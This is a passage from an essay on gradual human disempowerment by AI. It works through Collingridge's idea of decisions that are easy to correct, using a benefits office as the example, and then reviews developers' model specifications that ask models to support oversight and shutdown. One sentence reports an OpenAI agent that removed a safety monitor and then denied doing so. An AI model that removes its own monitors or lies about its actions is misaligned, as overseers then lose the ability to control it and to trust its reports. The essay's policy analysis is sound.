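If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be slower, takeover becomes much less likely, and gradual problems such as inequality, concentrated power and weaker democracy become the main ones. This supports the fifth premise. But slower change also makes these problems easier to correct. While employers and governments still need people, those people can vote, strike and change the rules, so permanent disempowerment is much less likely and the gradual problems would probably do less harm.

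AI's abilities could advance quickly while organisations adapt slowly. This would be a middle ground between *AI 2027* and the view of AI as normal technology, although Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say such a middle ground is hard to find. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect something close to this combination. They think AI will keep improving fast, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones such as research. They also think people and organisations will set the pace of change. For example, a new drug would still need years of clinical trials even if AI designed it in a day.

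The argument best fits a future in which AI becomes good enough to replace most people, but companies and governments take decades to replace them, one reasonable decision at a time. Kapoor and colleagues are more hopeful about this future than Kulveit and colleagues because they see institutions as a source of stability. But they also think those institutions need serious reform. Citizens will find it much easier to insist on that reform while their governments still depend on them.

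## Acting before the effects are known

A society that waits for proof of slow harm from AI may get that proof only when the change is very hard to reverse. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, quoted by the Technology Liberation Front, therefore wants people to control technologies "upstream", before they are deeply entrenched. Collingridge doubted that people know enough at that stage to choose the right controls. He proposed instead making decisions that would be easy to correct later, when people know more.

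### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge, as quoted by Croy, defines a decision as easy to correct when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply", does little damage in the meantime and costs little to put right.

Genus and Stirling describe several ways to achieve this. People can keep more than one option in use so that they never depend on a single technology. They can prefer options with low fixed costs, because they lose less if they change their minds. They can choose many small units instead of a few large ones. They can also keep monitoring a technology after it becomes entrenched. Collingridge applied these ideas to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

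In some ways AI is much easier to correct than a nuclear power station. An office can often replace one company's model with another's within weeks. But only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and changing supplier does not bring back the staff who used to do the work.

Collingridge also described self-fulfilling forecasts. Energy planners expected demand for electricity to rise, so they built more power stations, and customers then used more electricity because it was plentiful. Similarly, a ministry that expected AI to do all its casework could stop training caseworkers, and the resulting shortage would make AI look necessary.

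Collingridge's preference for small steps, which he took from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, is an awkward answer to the problem of slow change. The insurance office could easily have reversed any one of its steps, but not all of them together. An office that follows his advice should therefore ask every year how hard it would be to return to where it started, as well as to undo the latest step.

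### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office has 100 caseworkers who decide 100,000 claims a year, at £60 a claim. An AI system would decide them for £5 each, saving £5.5 million a year, and would pay people in a day instead of six weeks. The office has good reasons to buy the system, but it could do so in a way that lets it reverse the decision later.

First, it could keep some caseworkers who don't use AI. If each experienced caseworker can train three others in a year, the number it keeps determines how quickly it could go back to deciding claims without AI.

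| Share of claims that staff decide | Caseworkers | Savings given up each year | Years to get back to 100 caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | £0 | Unknown |
| 1% | 1 | £55,000 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | £550,000 | 2 |
| 25% | 25 | £1,375,000 | 1 |

These caseworkers should probably work without AI for months at a time, because the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI were still using it on other days.

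If the office randomly chooses which claims staff decide, those claims also provide a comparison group for the AI system. Suppose an independent panel rechecks a sample of decisions and finds that staff wrongly refuse 4% of claims and the system 3%. The system looks better on average, but among people with irregular earnings, who make 5% of the claims, it wrongly refuses 20% and staff 8%. If staff decide 10,000 claims, about 500 will come from this group, and staff will wrongly refuse about 40 of them where the system would have wrongly refused 100. The comparison would be unfair if staff got only the difficult claims, because they would make more mistakes even if they were better at the job.

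The office could also start in three of its ten districts and compare them with the rest for two years. The comparison could show whether local charities still know how to challenge a refusal, which comparing individual claims cannot do. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, recommends a similarly experimental approach to legislation. But comparing districts cannot reveal an effect that reaches all of them at once, such as a national shortage of people who understand benefits law.

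If a law that permits automated decisions expires after four years, its supporters need a majority to renew it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until its opponents win a majority to repeal it. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

Renewal would be a more meaningful decision if the office first had to show that it could manage without the system. Once a year, one district could switch it off for two weeks and measure the backlog. The contract could require the supplier to hand over all records in a form that other systems can read. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, says that engineers can likewise design infrastructure so that people can remove it if it proves useless or harmful.

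Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows the value and limits of these measures. From the mid-2010s, the government automatically estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes by averaging their annual tax records, without any AI. It then demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. If staff had checked a random tenth of the cases properly, they would have found the error within weeks. But a comparison group like this helps only if someone with power wants to know the answer, and the scheme ran until 2019 even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful.

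That is partly why Collingridge thought learning by trial and error requires groups to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide which groups count as affected. Claimants' organisations would be an obvious choice here, but a veto would also let one of them block a system that pays most people sooner.

### How much to spend on keeping options open

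Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Suppose being stuck with a failing system would cost the benefits office and its claimants £50 million. Giving up £550,000 a year to keep ten caseworkers would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of that loss by more than 1.1 percentage points. An official in 2026 would have to guess both the size of the loss and how much keeping the caseworkers would reduce its probability.

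Croy is right that Collingridge can't avoid prediction altogether, but a rough guess may be enough when the insurance costs a tenth of the savings. Croy accepts the more modest rule that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. He thinks less flexibility can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS.

A benefits office can afford to keep some claims with human staff because it has no competitors. An insurance company that kept a tenth of its claims with human staff would have higher costs than its rivals. Collingridge saw competition as one of the main obstacles to correcting technology, because firms try to get ahead on the existing path and stop exploring others. Private firms would probably need a law that required all of them to keep some work with human staff.

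### What to measure

The usual economic figures do not measure how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws are becoming. The table combines some of their indicators with others that an office could use.

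| What to track | Possible indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over the economy | Share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make | Decisions that managers approve without thinking |
| Influence over government | Share of benefit refusals that an official reviews first | Whether the official could realistically say no |
| Ability to understand the law | Length and complexity of new laws | Simple laws that AI systems apply in complicated ways |
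| Skill | Accuracy of staff on random claims without AI | Skills that nobody thought to test |
| Independence of judgement | Share of deliberately planted AI errors that staff catch | Mistakes that staff and AI both make |
| Influence over culture | Share of popular songs, articles and videos that people made | How far AI shaped what those people made |

Counting how often officials overrule an AI system can be a misleading measure of their independent judgement. Suppose the system gets 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and tired officials overrule it 200 times at random. The number of overrulings matches the number of mistakes, but on average the officials would correct only four mistakes and reverse 196 good decisions, leaving 392 wrong decisions instead of 200.

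Planting errors in the work that officials review would show whether their reviews were getting worse. If they caught 60 of 100 planted errors in the first year and 20 in the fifth, the decline would be clear. But once their pay depended on the result, they would learn to spot the planted errors and might check less carefully for others. Christiano described this problem with measurable targets in 2019.

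Those who measure the effects should also have competitors. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s, the findings of one leading authority on lead, Kehoe, determined a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no outside standard to be measured against. They also do not know how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, or at what point a loss of influence becomes critical. Even crude measurements would be worth starting now, because nobody can collect a baseline afterwards. An office that wants to know in 2036 how much skill its staff have lost will need a record of what they could do in 2026.

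### Warning signs of a tipping point

A society would benefit from knowing when it was nearing a change that would be hard to reverse. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described a possible warning sign in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). A lake may stay clear for years as fertiliser washes into it, then suddenly turn murky, and stay murky even if the fertiliser is reduced to its earlier level. Before such a tipping point, a system tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, even if its average condition looks the same.

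Suppose a fraction *a* of any disturbance to a system remains after a day, and each day brings a new random disturbance with a variance (the average squared distance from normal) of 1. The system's variance *V* settles where *V* = *a*²*V* + 1, so *V* = 1/(1 − *a*²). As *a* approaches 1, the system takes longer to recover and fluctuates more.

| Fraction left after a day | Days for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance |
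|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | About 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | About 69 | 50 |

Someone who knew nothing about lakes could therefore look for growing fluctuations and for measurements that increasingly resemble those of the day before. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this by gradually adding predatory fish to a small American lake. In 2011 they reported that warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

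The method is much less promising for societies. It needs frequent measurements of the right thing over a long period, and nobody measures citizens' influence daily. Carpenter's team could compare their lake with an undisturbed one nearby, but we have no world without AI to compare ours with. Fluctuations can also grow for unrelated reasons, such as a pandemic. They can even shrink as danger grows, because a country whose government uses AI to predict and suppress protests will look calmer than one whose government doesn't. Most importantly, citizens might lose influence steadily without any tipping point, and then there would be no such signal to find.

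Recovery time is still useful on a smaller scale. When a new benefits law causes a burst of wrong decisions, the office could record how long it takes to return to its usual error rate. If recovery took three weeks in 2027 and nine weeks after a similar change in 2031, the office would be getting worse at correcting itself, whether or not it was near a tipping point.

### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

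Kulveit and colleagues recommend four kinds of response, including measurement and direct limits on AI's influence. To limit that influence, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenues to support people and subsidise human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that acts alone may fall behind.

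Kulveit and colleagues would also strengthen people's influence. Democracies could make decisions faster and represent people better, and laws could require AI systems to produce results that people can understand. Citizens could also have AI delegates that argue for their interests. A delegate could read a 900-page bill overnight and tell a claimant which clause would cut her benefits. But if forty thousand delegates reply to a consultation and the ministry's own AI system summarises the replies, the citizens still depend on officials being willing to listen. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

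The last group of proposals is for a research programme on how to keep a whole civilisation of people and AI systems serving human interests. Making each system obey its instructions would not achieve this. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing picture of what success would look like, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours is also unsure which measures would work best. The precautions for the benefits office are much more concrete, but they protect only that office.

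### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to write human control into the rules for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. One of its five main values is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that models should support oversight, correction and shutdown. A model may warn someone who is about to send an angry email, but it should not privately decide what that person "really" wants, or what future society should choose.

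In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to be one of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have traditionally needed. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task and requires the company's models to accept being shut down, THE Journal reported. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

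A government that trained its own models could leave out Anthropic's rule. Models also don't always follow their rules. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Even models that obeyed their developers' rules perfectly would do little about slow change. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can alter, and its most basic value is faithfulness to what people intend, so an insurance manager who intends to stop hiring trainees will get faithful help. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. This is a sensible precaution against AI systems that impose their own idea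 of the good, but it leaves no model responsible for the combined effect of millions of reasonable requests. Anthropic's rule has a similar gap, because gradual disempowerment may never involve an illegitimate order that Claude could refuse.

Some people at these companies recognise the larger problem. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry has silently accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. Ball said people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called human control a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how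 far it exceeds people. OpenAI earns more when people hand more work to its models, so outsiders have good reason to want such limits in law.

### The case against acting early

Precautions can deprive people of benefits. If the benefits office delayed its AI system for two years, 200,000 claimants would each wait an extra 41 days, which adds up to about 22,000 years of waiting for money. Some would fall into debt or be evicted. In medicine, patients can die because of a delay. This is a strong argument against banning useful AI until someone proves it safe, but a weaker one against keeping some claims with staff. If staff handled a random tenth of claims over the same two years, the extra waiting would fall to about 2,200 years, and the office could reduce it further by paying those claimants a provisional amount on the first day.

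Early rules may also target the wrong harm. Britain regulated powered road vehicles long before 1908, the date of Collingridge's car example. A law of 1865 limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was worried about frightened horses and damaged roads. The rules held back early motoring until 1896 and did nothing about smog or lead. Parliament could correct this mistake, but took 31 years to do so. An expiry date would have forced it to reconsider much sooner.

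People with power may use early action to protect themselves. The R Street Institute cites England's Statute of Labourers of 1351, which tried to freeze wages after the Black Death and threatened workers who changed jobs with prison. Landlords benefited from the law, though it eventually failed. Large AI companies could also welcome expensive safety rules, because a £500,000 audit would be a nuisance to a supplier with £100 million in sales but would ruin one with £1 million. Governments could pay for the audits themselves or exempt small trials, and requiring records to be portable would help new competitors. Human caseworkers also have jobs to protect, so their union would probably support the rule about keeping a tenth of claims whether or not it helped claimants.

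The R Street Institute also attributes some of America's economic growth to its light regulation of the early internet. The US and eurozone economies were about the same size in the mid-1990s, and the US economy is now nearly twice as large, though the institute accepts that the causes are complex. Light regulation also let social media spread among children, so the same history supports arguments both for and against regulating early.

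A deeper objection is that early action could preserve today's mistaken values, just as similar action in 1750 would have preserved slavery. A rule that only humans may judge benefit claims might one day look like prejudice, especially if human officials discriminated more than AI systems. This objection applies much less to measures that keep several options open than to permanent bans, because a later generation can drop them. But even these measures involve value judgements. Paying people to maintain a skill assumes that the skill may be worth having, and the money could have gone to claimants.

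Some people would rather wait because better AI may solve these problems by default, an objection 80,000 Hours mentions. AI tutors might train new caseworkers in months, so it makes sense to spend less on preserving skills that AI could help people relearn. But the prospect of better AI is a poor reason to let people lose their power to choose, because the people who control the AI by then might not want to give that power back.

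The right amount of precaution depends on whether people could still correct a mistake. A school that wants to try an AI tutor may need only a comparison group and a one-year contract, but a government that wants AI to command its police should have to meet much stricter conditions before it starts.
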